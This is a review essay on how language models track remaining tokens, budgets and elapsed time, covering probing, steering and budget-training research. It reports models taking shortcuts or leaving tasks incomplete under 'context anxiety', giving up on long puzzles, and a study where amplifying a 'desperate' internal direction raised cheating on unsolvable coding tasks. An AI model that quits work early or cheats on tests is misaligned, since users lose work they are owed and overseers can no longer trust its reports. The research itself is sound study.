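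*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out a chain of thought before their final answer. Linear probes on the model's internal state just before the chain of thought began predicted the chain's length with a correlation above 0.8, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Across maths problems at five levels of difficulty, the average state for each harder level was shifted from that of the easiest level in almost exactly the same direction, and the shift grew with difficulty.

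Adding this direction to the state made the reasoning longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter and usually less accurate. The length of the final answer hardly changed. This is stronger evidence of a causal role than a probe provides, but the direction came from comparing hard problems with easy ones, not long answers with short ones, so the models may represent difficulty, which then affects how long they reason. The edits also strongly changed the probability of the token that ends the chain of thought. A model that only adjusts its chance of stopping at each step, with no forecast of the total length, would behave the same way.

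### Progress through a chain of thought

In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) predicted relative progress, *p* = *t*/*T*, rather than the number of tokens left. In two open DeepSeek reasoning models, a linear probe on the last layer recovered progress through maths problems as well as a small nonlinear network did.

Progress can be converted into remaining length, because

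*r* = *t*(1 − *p*) / *p*

but a small error in progress can become a large error in tokens. After 100 tokens of a 1,000-token chain of thought, the true progress is 10% and 900 tokens remain. An estimate of 5% implies that 1,900 remain, while 15% implies about 570. After 900 tokens, when 100 remain, estimates of 85% and 95% imply about 160 and 50. A progress bar can therefore look accurate from the start and still say little about how long the user will have to wait.

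Estimated progress fell at words such as "wait", "hmm" and "again", and rose at "right" and "okay". This agrees with the jump that Merzouk and colleagues found, but these changes could also reflect the words themselves. In a single example, estimated progress dropped when a model had solved a problem and started to check the answer by another method, which makes sense given the extra work ahead.

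Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether such probes detect more than position and typical length. They divided each chain of thought into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify, from the model's state, which part it was writing. The best probe for Qwen3-4B was right 36% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Its accuracy fell to 21% on chains of more than 16,000 tokens, which were longer than any in its training data.

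They then compared probes with predictors that used only the number of tokens so far and the usual length of a chain of thought. On maths problems where Qwen3-0.6B produced shorter chains, these simple predictors were off by about 24 percentage points and the best probe by 19. Always predicting 50% would be off by about 25 points. The probe therefore uses some information beyond position and typical length, but is still inaccurate.

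Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained models to state their progress as a percentage while reasoning. The best version of Qwen3-4B was off by 16 percentage points on maths. Little of this error seems to come from chance, because when the original Qwen3-4B continued the same partial chain of reasoning eight times, the true progress at that point varied by only 2.7 points on average. On puzzles outside maths, the simple predictors often did better than the trained models.

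### Making answers longer or shorter

Merzouk and colleagues changed the length of Llama's GSM8K answers by pushing its state along the probe's direction. In layer 24, this moved the average from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. The effect depended heavily on the layer. At half the maximum strength used for the layer 24 range, a push towards longer answers made 67% of answers reach the 1,024-token cutoff in layer 16, but made answers shorter in layer 8. The researchers chose layer 24 after seeing these results, tested steering on only one model and one dataset, and did not check whether the steered answers were correct.

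Eisenstadt and colleagues pushed the larger of their two models towards higher progress and counted its correct answers out of 420. When they stopped the model at 512 tokens, the push raised the number from 36 to 100. At 2,048 tokens, it raised the number only from 278 to 284, while asking the model to be concise raised it to 316.

They conclude that the progress direction is an active control signal in the model's computation, but their edit can't show this. They changed the state *h* in the last layer, where all that remains is to turn it into a score for each possible next token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, that score is *u*·*h*, where *u* is a vector for the token. Adding *αθ*, a multiple of the progress direction, changes the score to

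*u*·*h* + *α*(*u*·*θ*)

The edit therefore adds a fixed amount to each token's score. This could favour words that are common late in a chain of thought over words such as "wait", even if no part of the network used the progress estimate.

Other edits can change length. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) lengthened and shortened a DeepSeek model's reasoning with a vector made from one example of long and short reasoning. Moon and colleagues changed the length of summaries by scaling units that track how many tokens the model has written. The length of an answer depends on its detail, style and amount of checking, so many directions could affect it without representing how much is left. Merzouk and colleagues say that showing a model uses its own estimate of how much is left would require removing or replacing that estimate during ordinary generation.

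### Does the error follow Weber's law?

Under Weber's law, an estimate of 400 remaining tokens should be about four times as uncertain as an estimate of 100. None of these studies tests this directly. Merzouk and colleagues report average errors for whole datasets, which would hide any such trend.

The evidence is indirect and conflicting. Eisenstadt and colleagues found that their probe's error in relative progress stayed low for chains of thought of different lengths. An error of 10 percentage points is 50 tokens in a 500-token chain and 200 tokens in a 2,000-token chain, so a constant error in progress means the error in tokens grows in proportion to total length. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues found that their trained models' error in progress generally grew with length on maths problems but showed no consistent increase on the other puzzles. The maths result would make the error in tokens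 grow faster than total length. Both studies grouped errors by total length, not by the amount remaining.

Unlike an estimate of visible dots, a forecast is also subject to error because the future is uncertain. Suppose each remaining step of an answer takes 40 tokens on average, with an independent standard deviation of 20. Ten steps then take 400 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 63, or 16%. Forty steps take 1,600, with a standard deviation of 126, or 8%. The relative uncertainty shrinks as the remaining length grows, contrary to Weber's law. But if the model had a constant chance of stopping at each token, the standard deviation would always be about as large as the expected remaining length. Errors could then be proportional to the forecast even if the model's internal scale were exact.

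Real answers may not fit either case. *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* (2026) allows the chance of stopping to change during the answer and derives that lengths approach a normal distribution. *Robust Length Prediction* instead describes lengths as heavy-tailed, meaning a few answers run far longer than the rest.

To separate this uncertainty from errors in the model's estimate, researchers could continue the same partial answer many times. The state at that point is the same each time, so the probe gives a single estimate, *r̂*, and

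average squared error = variance of the actual remaining lengths + (*r̂* − their average)²

A better estimate could remove only the last term. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues generated eight continuations from each of 3,000 partial chains per model, so researchers could use a similar dataset to plot this term against the average remaining length. However, a probe trained to minimise squared error pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, which tends to make them too low when a lot remains and too high near the end. Researchers would have to separate that bias from the scatter among estimates for partial answers with the same average remaining length, because Weber's law predicts only the scatter.

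## Token budgets and context limits set from outside

The software running a model can stop it at any point, so an answer that the model would naturally end after 900 tokens can break off at 500. Besides such caps on single answers, a model may be limited by its context window and by a token budget for the whole task.

A model probably can't work out a token limit set from outside on its own, because the limit belongs to the deployment and need not appear in the text. A company can run the same model on the same prompt with a cap of 1,000 tokens or 100,000. Since the model's state depends only on the text so far, an unmentioned cap leaves the probabilities of the first 1,000 tokens unchanged. The model can take the limit into account only if someone states it, training has instilled a typical value, or the text contains clues.

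Some context window limits, such as GPT-2's 1,024 tokens, are built into the model. But operators can always set a lower limit, which the model cannot access directly.

Models behave as though unstated caps did not exist. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open reasoning model, graduate-level science questions with a cap of 4,000 tokens. The model hit the cap before finishing in 96% of cases. When the researchers kept its unfinished reasoning and inserted text that made it answer immediately, accuracy rose by 56 percentage points. The model had often done enough work to answer, but nothing had prompted it to stop.

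The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes a similar result from a small, informal test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a 250-token cap that the prompt didn't mention, 82% of the answers were cut off. When the prompt stated a budget of 500 tokens, every answer was correct, but the budget wasn't enforced, so answers could exceed it.

### What Anthropic tells its models

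Some Claude models receive automatic notices about their context window, a feature Anthropic calls "context awareness". According to the *Context windows* page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's software adds the window's size, 200,000 tokens, to the start of every request. After each tool call, it adds an update, such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining.

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 now receive these notices, and Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Context windows* also listed Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, with a window of a million tokens. The documentation does not explain the change.

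For most newer models, developers can set a task budget instead. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that the software inserts into the conversation as the model works. The budget covers the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the final text. In the documentation's example, a developer gives Claude 100,000 tokens to check code for security problems.

| Request | Tokens counted | Budget remaining |
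|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 of reasoning and a tool call | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 of tool results and 4,000 of reasoning and a tool call | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 of tool results and 6,000 for the report | 81,000 |

Each request resends the whole conversation, so the developer sends nearly 21,000 tokens in total. The countdown counts each token only once, and counted that way the task uses 19,000 tokens.

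The budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it, for instance to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. A separate setting caps the output of each request and stops the model when it reaches the cap. Task budgets must be at least 20,000 tokens, and Anthropic does not offer them in Claude Code, its coding agent. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 do not support task budgets and no longer support the automatic notices, so they depend on developers to mention a limit in the prompt.

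The text may not even show how many tokens have been used. In long tasks, developers often replace earlier messages with a short summary. If a developer's own code does this after 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget, the shortened conversation doesn't show that those tokens were used. The developer has to supply the remaining figure of 83,000, or the countdown restarts from 128,000.

A model that receives a countdown can copy the latest figure. But the older notices arrived only after tool calls, so a model that wrote a long passage between calls would have had to estimate how many tokens it had used since the last notice.

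### Does stating a limit work?

Without special training, models often fail to keep to a limit in the prompt. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that tightening a stated budget shortened answers only up to a point. With an unrealistically small budget, such as 10 tokens, answers grew longer again. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) reports that an explicit token budget could not reliably keep the reasoning of newer open models within the limit. Inserting the marker that ends the reasoning gave more direct control. Zavidnyi and colleagues likewise found that models not trained on stated budgets largely ignore them.

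A model may have no accurate count to compare with the limit, and regular reminders provide one. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes a tracker that shows an agent how many tool calls it has used and how many remain before each new step. The tracker requires no extra training.

But knowing the remaining budget is only half of what a model needs to decide whether it can finish. If the budget is *B*, the tokens used so far are *t*, and the rest of the task will take *r* tokens, the model can finish only if

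*r* ≤ *B* − *t*

A countdown gives the model the exact value of the right-hand side, but the model still has to estimate *r*, which for an agent includes work it has not yet planned.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this ability in models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. They let each agent run without a limit until it completed or failed a task, then replayed its work up to each step. At every step they told the model how much it had used and asked it either to give a range for what it still needed or to declare the task impossible within the budget. Because the estimates were made separately from the task, they used none of the budget.

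In all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In the two tasks with caps of a few thousand tokens, the true figure fell within the model's predicted range at most 46% of the time. The rate was 36% in one task and 21% in the other for GPT-5.2 Instant, and 9% and 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In runs that eventually failed, the models usually still predicted success when they had used 60% of the budget.

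These predictions still have some practical value. Stopping whenever a model predicted that a task was impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the task, its accuracy in judging whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but its predicted ranges still contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Judging whether a task is feasible seems much easier to teach than estimating how much it will require.

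### A limit learned in training

A model can also learn a limit that nobody states. Many reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. To save money, developers cap the length of each attempt, and an attempt that hits the cap without an answer gets no reward, so reasoning that would have succeeded with more tokens counts as a failure.

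Zavidnyi and colleagues call the result budget internalization. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then tested it under several limits on problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition.

| Token limit in the test | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
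| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Training helped the model a great deal with a limit of 8,000 tokens but made it worse with a higher limit. With a limit of 64,000, the original model used about 27,000 tokens on average, while models from three repetitions of the training used about 6,000. The same pattern appeared in two other model families.

Several variations of these controlled experiments suggest that the cut-off attempts contributed to the loss at 64,000 tokens. Training on easier problems, where fewer attempts hit the cap, gave a smaller gain at 8,000 tokens (12 percentage points instead of 41) and a smaller loss at 64,000 (7 instead of 22). Making the model answer when it reached the cap, instead of scoring the attempt as a failure, removed most of both the loss and the gain. In ordinary training on example answers, artificially shortened examples had the same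 harmful effect, but naturally short ones did not.

The model may have learned to reason more compactly without representing the number 8,000. To check whether the problem was only that models stopped too early, the researchers removed the final answer of a model trained with a 4,000-token cap, added "Wait", and made it continue, up to four times. Its AIME accuracy with a 64,000-token limit did not improve. However, this added fewer than 3,000 tokens, so the model still wrote far less than the original model. The test makes a simple stopping rule unlikely but does not show what the model could do with 27,000 tokens.

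A learned limit also reflects how developers trained the model, so if an operator later raises the cap from 8,000 tokens to 64,000, the model will behave as before.

### Training models to follow a stated budget

To make a model respond to the current limit, developers have to vary the limit during training and tell the model what it is. L1, one of the best-known methods, adds an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each problem. As *CODA* (2026) describes it, the target *n* varies between 128 and 10,000, and the reward is

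reward for the answer − 0.0003 × |*n* − actual length|

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction therefore lowers the reward by 0.3. *CtrlCoT* (2026) handles this step without reinforcement learning. It takes existing solutions of different lengths, adds each solution's length to its prompt as a request, and trains the model to reproduce the solution.

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also gives the model reminders, using software that inserts a special token after each eighth of the budget during generation. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model never has to keep track of more than 250 on its own. The markers show a fraction of the budget, so "half left" looks the same whether the budget is 2,000 or 10,000 tokens.

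Part of the reward depends on how close the answer's length *L* comes to the budget *B*:

length score = 1 − *γ* ((*B* − *L*) / *B*)², but never below 0

The factor *γ* is 1 for answers within the budget and 16 for longer ones, so the score reaches zero when an answer runs 25% over. An overrun of 200 tokens lowers the score to 0.84 with a budget of 2,000 but only to 0.99 with a budget of 10,000. In L1, the same overrun always lowers the score by 0.06. BudgetThinker's scoring rule thus allows larger errors for larger budgets, much as Weber's law describes. If a model trained this way showed Weber-like errors, they might come from the scoring rule rather than from a compressed internal scale.

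Wen and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on budgets of 6,000 tokens, then 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000. On a set of maths problems, the share of answers it finished within a 2,000-token budget rose from 47% after the first stage to 86.8% after the last. With a 10,000-token budget, the share rose from 85.6% to 98.6%. The researchers also report that its answers used more of the available budget than those of a rival method without markers. This suggests that the model adjusted to the stated budget rather than simply learning to write less, which would also have raised these shares.

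Other methods train a model for a single budget. *LACONIC* (2026) brought a small model's average answer below a chosen length between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and kept it there. This saves money but, like budget internalization, builds the limit into the weights.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides the clearest test of whether a system uses the stated budget. A separate controller reads the remaining budget and inserts phrases that steer another model's reasoning. When the researchers replaced the remaining budget with random values, token use levelled off at about 5,000, largely regardless of the budget requested. When they removed the figure, token use levelled off at about 11,000. The controller evidently relied on the number it received and had no adequate count of its own.

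### Where a model keeps a target length

The most detailed study of how a model represents a stated length target used sentences, not budgets of thousands of tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues, who found the three countdown heads in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, first looked for where the model stores the target. They asked it for sentences with a set number of words and a chosen final word. In a prompt such as "Write a 10-word sentence", they replaced the model's internal state at "-word" with the state from a prompt that asked for fewer words. Llama then became much more likely to write the final word at the shorter length.

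Editing the target worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and then largely stopped working. The model seems to copy the target from the number to the next token, where the countdown heads in layer 18 read it, so later edits come too late to affect the countdown. The mechanism also becomes less precise as targets grow, with a median error of just under four words at a target of 24 words.

Llama stores a target length in a similar form when it has to infer the length. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the vectors that the countdown heads read in requests for a sentence of *k* words with those at the ends of equal-length strings of characters. The string length that matched best rose almost linearly with the requested word count (*r*² of 0.93 to 0.97). This supports the idea that a model can infer a limit, but only if the text contains clues, such as earlier strings of the same length or a label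 showing that a 64-character code follows. A cap on output leaves no such clue until it cuts an answer off, which is too late to help with that answer.

Probes on other models offer weaker evidence. Moon and colleagues found that some units became more active as prompts specified the length more precisely. *LARFT* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to follow length instructions, then tried to predict each answer's length from the model's state at the answer's first and last tokens. Deeper layers were more informative at the first token, while early layers were more informative at the last. The paper interprets the first-token result as planning, but if the prompt states a length and the model obeys, a probe can predict the answer's length by decoding the length given in the instruction.

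### Context anxiety

A model that acts on a wrong estimate of its remaining context may do worse than one that ignores the limit. After moving its coding agent Devin to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company Cognition reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) that the model summarised its progress and hurried to finish as it approached the end of its context window. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete while it still had plenty of room. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name is not evidence that the model felt anxious.

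The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise figures. Shao and colleagues found that models repeat certain values when estimating the length of a prompt, which suggests that a precise figure need not come from a precise count. Instructions not to hurry helped only when Cognition put them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Switching on a million-token window but using no more than 200,000 tokens of it worked better. According to Anthropic's documentation, the stated budget matches the window available to the request, so this probably worked by raising the budget stated to the model.

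This is a field report from engineers who used the model intensively. It contains no error rates for the estimates, no controlled comparison of the fixes, and no explanation of why a model that receives usage notices would misjudge how much room it has left.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour systematically in *Lost in Context*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. Other language models then searched the six models' reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write.

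Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up for this reason in 5% of its failures, the lowest share of any model, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 73%, the highest. The share was 11% for Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's report. Igbinedion and colleagues compared answers from the same model with the same number of disks. When the reasoning contained such worries, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower and correct answers were 54% longer.

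The researchers say models give up because they estimate their token use poorly. When models expressed anxiety, they overestimated it by 24% on average, and otherwise they underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers obtained each estimate by showing the model its finished solution and asking how many tokens it contained. An estimate made afterwards can't have caused the model to give up, although it may reflect a tendency that was present earlier.

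The accuracy is also lower partly by definition, since a model that declines to list all the moves can't produce a correct list. Some of the worries may have been justified. The paper estimates that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, so the 4,095 moves for 12 disks would take about 102,000 tokens, well over their output cap of 64,000. That estimate may be too high, because the paper also reports 2% accuracy for Sonnet 4.5 on those puzzles, which would be impossible if a full solution exceeded the cap. The prompts did not mention the cap, so the models had to guess whether the answer would fit.

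Compared with the consensus of three people on 50 examples, the detector had a false-positive rate of 21% and missed 20% of real cases. In a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, anxious answers were again less accurate, but correct ones were shorter instead of longer.

The comparisons between anxious and calm answers are correlational, but the paper also includes a controlled experiment. The researchers trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on correct reasoning that contained no such worries, using only puzzles with an even number of disks. On seven-disk puzzles, which were absent from the training set, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 63% to 34%.

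Accuracy improved much less clearly. With five disks, the model solved 25 of 30 puzzles, compared with 23 before training. Training on all correct reasoning, including the anxious examples, reduced this to 14, so removing those examples mattered. On small grids, the model solved nine and seven of 30 problems after the two kinds of training, compared with one originally, so most of that gain can't come from removing the anxious examples. The experiment shows that training can make models express such worries less often, but not that it makes them better at estimating tokens.

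### The "desperate" vector

Anthropic researchers have also examined a model's internal states as it reasoned about its token use. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal states over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a direction, or "emotion vector".

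They then examined transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios. In one coding session, the model wrote that it had reached 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. At that point, activity rose along the "desperate" vector and fell along the "happy" vector. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter summary, stresses that such findings do not show whether models feel anything.

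The link to token budgets rests on this single transcript, which the researchers chose from those with the highest activity. People often write about running out of something in desperate terms, so the vector may have responded to that kind of language, whether or not it affected how the model handled its budget.

Sofroniew and colleagues ran their controlled experiments with the vector on other tasks. In seven programming problems that could not be solved honestly, changing the "desperate" activity from strongly suppressed to strongly increased raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. No experiment has tested the whole chain that the two findings might suggest, in which a shortage of tokens makes the model desperate and desperation leads it to take shortcuts.

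Another experiment in the paper is a good model for such a test. The researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, and the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became dangerous. They could similarly give Sonnet 4.5 the same half-finished task, changing only the stated number of tokens remaining, and measure both the activity of the "desperate" vector and the number of shortcuts. If shortcuts became more common as the number of tokens fell, and suppressing the vector prevented the increase, that would be good evidence for the link.

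## Elapsed clock time

A brain stays active even when nothing new happens, so its state can reflect how much time has passed. Some of the clearest evidence comes from time cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire in sequence after an event, each at its own delay.

In *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022) recorded 625 hippocampal neurons in four rats. Each rat examined an object for three seconds, ran on a treadmill for eight seconds, then used its memory of the object to work out which of two pots held a reward. During the run, 159 of the neurons acted as time cells. Those that fired later in the run also fired for longer.

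Averaging over trials could create this pattern artificially. If a cell always fires for half a second but starts earlier in some trials than in others, its average response will last longer than half a second. Cao and colleagues therefore estimated each cell's timing separately in every trial, and the width of the response still grew linearly with the delay. The cells' preferred times were also evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so about as many cells preferred delays between one and two seconds as between two and four.

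Time cell sequences may not extend to longer intervals. Yuan, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state*, recorded 377 neurons from five rats during waits of 10 and 30 seconds. Reliable time cells covered only about the first five seconds, whether the rats ran or rested. Other cells then became active and often stayed active for the rest of the wait. Some of the wide, late responses in an eight-second delay might belong to this sustained activity rather than to a logarithmic sequence. The rats did not have to judge time in either experiment, so neither shows that animals use time cells to do so.

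Other neurons encode time monotonically by ramping, meaning their firing rises or falls steadily during an interval. In 2003, Matthew Leon and Michael Shadlen reported ramping in area LIP of monkeys that were judging whether a light had stayed on for longer or shorter than a remembered standard. When people and animals time an interval, their errors grow roughly in proportion to its length, as Weber's law describes.

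Unlike a brain, a transformer computes nothing between requests. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls this time the model's "standby state". The model can't distinguish a user's reply sent after five seconds from the same reply sent after five days, unless software adds the time to the text.

### Converting tokens into seconds

Wang and colleagues propose that models can still infer elapsed time from the amount of text, an idea they call the token-time hypothesis. It relies on a simple conversion:

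time = tokens × seconds per token

To work out elapsed time, a model with a perfect count of its own tokens would still need to know how fast it was generating them. As with the report-writing agent, this rate varies and usually doesn't appear in the text. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a provider's servers and 20 seconds on a consumer's computer. Some providers also offer the same model at different speeds.

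Converting token counts to time works even less well for text that the model receives. Wang and colleagues point out that a user might think for minutes before typing a few words, or paste in a long document within a second. Tool calls can be more extreme. If a two-hour call returns 12 tokens, each token represents 600 seconds, but an agent that assumed its own speed of 60 tokens per second would estimate the delay at 0.2 seconds.

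### Does comparing two texts test a sense of time?

Wang and colleagues showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to generate. The two answers in each pair differed greatly in length. In the basic version, the prompt stated that the same model had written both at a constant speed. Other versions added token counts or start and end times. Some of these times showed that the longer answer had taken less time to generate, so the correct choice depended on the times rather than the lengths.

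| Model | Text only | Token counts added | Times added | Contradictory times | Contradictory times and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 93% | 81% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 99% | 77% | 48% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 100% | 97% | 83% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 100% | 93% | 74% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 88% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 92% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

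Wang and colleagues' results show that language models associate text length with generation time, and that the two reasoning models at the bottom of the table rely on stated times even when the lengths point to a different answer. The results don't support the paper's conclusion that language models can perceive the passage of time, because the models compare two finished answers that they didn't write and never have to track time as it passes. At a constant speed, the longer text always takes longer to generate, so a model only has to judge which text is longer. When the prompt includes start and end times, it only has to subtract them.

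In a second experiment, the researchers added to each question a sentence saying that the user was in a hurry. Answers became 5% to 11% shorter on average, depending on the question set, with little or no loss of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that this might reflect a learned association between "quick" and "brief" rather than an understanding that generating tokens takes time.

In the third experiment, each model played a game where it had to find a bomb on a grid before a timer ran out, and longer reasoning used up more time. Two of the four models wrote less as the deadline approached. However, the prompt showed the remaining seconds at every step, so the models could have responded to that number without tracking time themselves.

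Garikaparthi instead asked models to predict how long they would take on 68 tasks, such as writing code and summarising text. GPT-5 typically predicted about six times the actual duration and GPT-4o nearly four times. Two small open models' predictions did not correlate significantly with the actual durations. GPT-5 may have judged mainly by how difficult a task sounded. In 11 pairs where the harder-sounding task finished sooner, it picked the slower task only twice.

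Models could in principle estimate a task's duration better after finishing it, when the length of their output is available as evidence. GPT-5 did come closer, with an average estimate of 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8. When GPT-4o worked as an agent with tools, it underestimated instead, reporting "30 seconds" for tasks that had run for 10 minutes.

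### Negotiating against a deadline

A model might estimate time poorly when asked but still adjust its behaviour as a deadline approaches. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, with pairs of agents negotiating a job offer, including the salary, bonus and holidays. The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to reach a deal. In one condition they learned the limit only at the start, and in the other every message also showed the remaining time.

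Agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations without the updates and 97 of 300 with them. Opening offers barely changed in value, but agents were much more likely to accept an offer. When the researchers replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine turns, agents reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. The model could clearly negotiate, although a turn limit also makes the task easier because writing long messages doesn't use up the limit.

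The software counted each message as taking the time needed to say it aloud at 150 words per minute. The agents' instructions explained this rule, so the agents could have worked out most of the elapsed time from the transcript. Without updates, an average negotiation contained 627 words, or about 250 seconds of speech, while the average limit was 300 seconds. The model usually ran out of time, even though it had been given the speaking rate and the conversion from tokens to time was nearly accurate in this experiment.

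Sehgal and colleagues also found the effect without the speaking rule, when they repeated the experiment with shorter time limits to keep the task difficult. With a 30-second limit, showing the remaining time raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 1% to 84%. With two minutes or more, nearly every negotiation succeeded whether or not the remaining time was shown.

It is less clear that the agents failed because they lost track of time, since they might have had a reasonable estimate but not treated it as a reason to settle. When each message carried the warning "Deadline approaching-act with urgency" instead of a countdown, the agents made even more deals, although the warning was the same at every turn and didn't include the time left.

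Two later experiments further distinguished between the possible explanations. One repeated the original time limit at every turn, to test whether the agents only needed a reminder that a deadline existed. The other told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. The two experiments were separate, and each had its own comparison conditions.

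| Information or instruction | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reminder experiment* | | | |
| Limit stated once | 40.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 |
| Limit repeated every turn | 47.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Remaining time shown | 68.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| *Tracking experiment* | | | |
| Limit stated once | 43.3 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| Told to track time | 55.7 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| Remaining time shown | 70.3 | 23.7 | 35.3 |

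Repeating the limit helped a little or not at all, so reminding the agents of it explains only a small part of the countdown's benefit. The instruction to track time had different effects in each model. GPT-5.1-chat-latest made more deals when it estimated the remaining time itself than when it was given the exact figure, which suggests it could have tracked time well enough but usually didn't unless asked. The instruction may also have worked as another warning to hurry. Sehgal and colleagues report how many deals the agents made but not how accurate their estimates were, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

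The instruction did not help GPT-5-mini and could seriously hurt its performance. With a 300-second limit and no speaking rule, the instruction reduced the share of deals from 98% to 52%.

The benefit of the countdown also depends on the model. It was statistically significant in five of the ten model configurations tested. Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off made deals in about 31% of negotiations with or without the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made almost no deals in either condition, so we can learn little about timing from its results. The researchers did not test people on the same task, so it is unknown how many deals people would have made without a clock.

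### Acting on out-of-date information

An agent that has looked up a share price can safely reuse it a few seconds later but should check again after an hour. The transcript alone doesn't show how long the user waited before asking again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents repeat lookups at the right times. They built 1,864 conversations about topics that change at different speeds, from regulations to stock markets. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the user's last question.

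Human annotators judged whether the agent should answer from the earlier result or use the tool again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases where the annotators had a clear preference and compared those preferences with the choices of 18 models. The score gives equal weight to cases where people wanted the agent to use the tool again and cases where they didn't, so guessing scores 50%.

Without timestamps, the three versions of each conversation were identical, so a poor score was almost inevitable, and the best model scored just over 55%. But no model scored above 65% even when every message had a timestamp. Most models responded to the timestamps by using tools more often in general, including when people thought it unnecessary.

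Models also made more tool calls in longer conversations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models use the number of turns to estimate how old the information is, which is a crude version of the token-time conversion. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp.

Telling the models to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training small open models on the human preferences greatly improved all of them. This suggests that the models could learn to use timestamps but had lacked practice.

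Newer models still make mistakes when a task depends on timing. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents in a simulated home on tasks such as running a device for a set time, checking its effect, and canceling a scheduled action that had become unsafe. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol models each did so in 8. With so few tasks, the difference between the models means little.

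### Supplying time as a hidden signal

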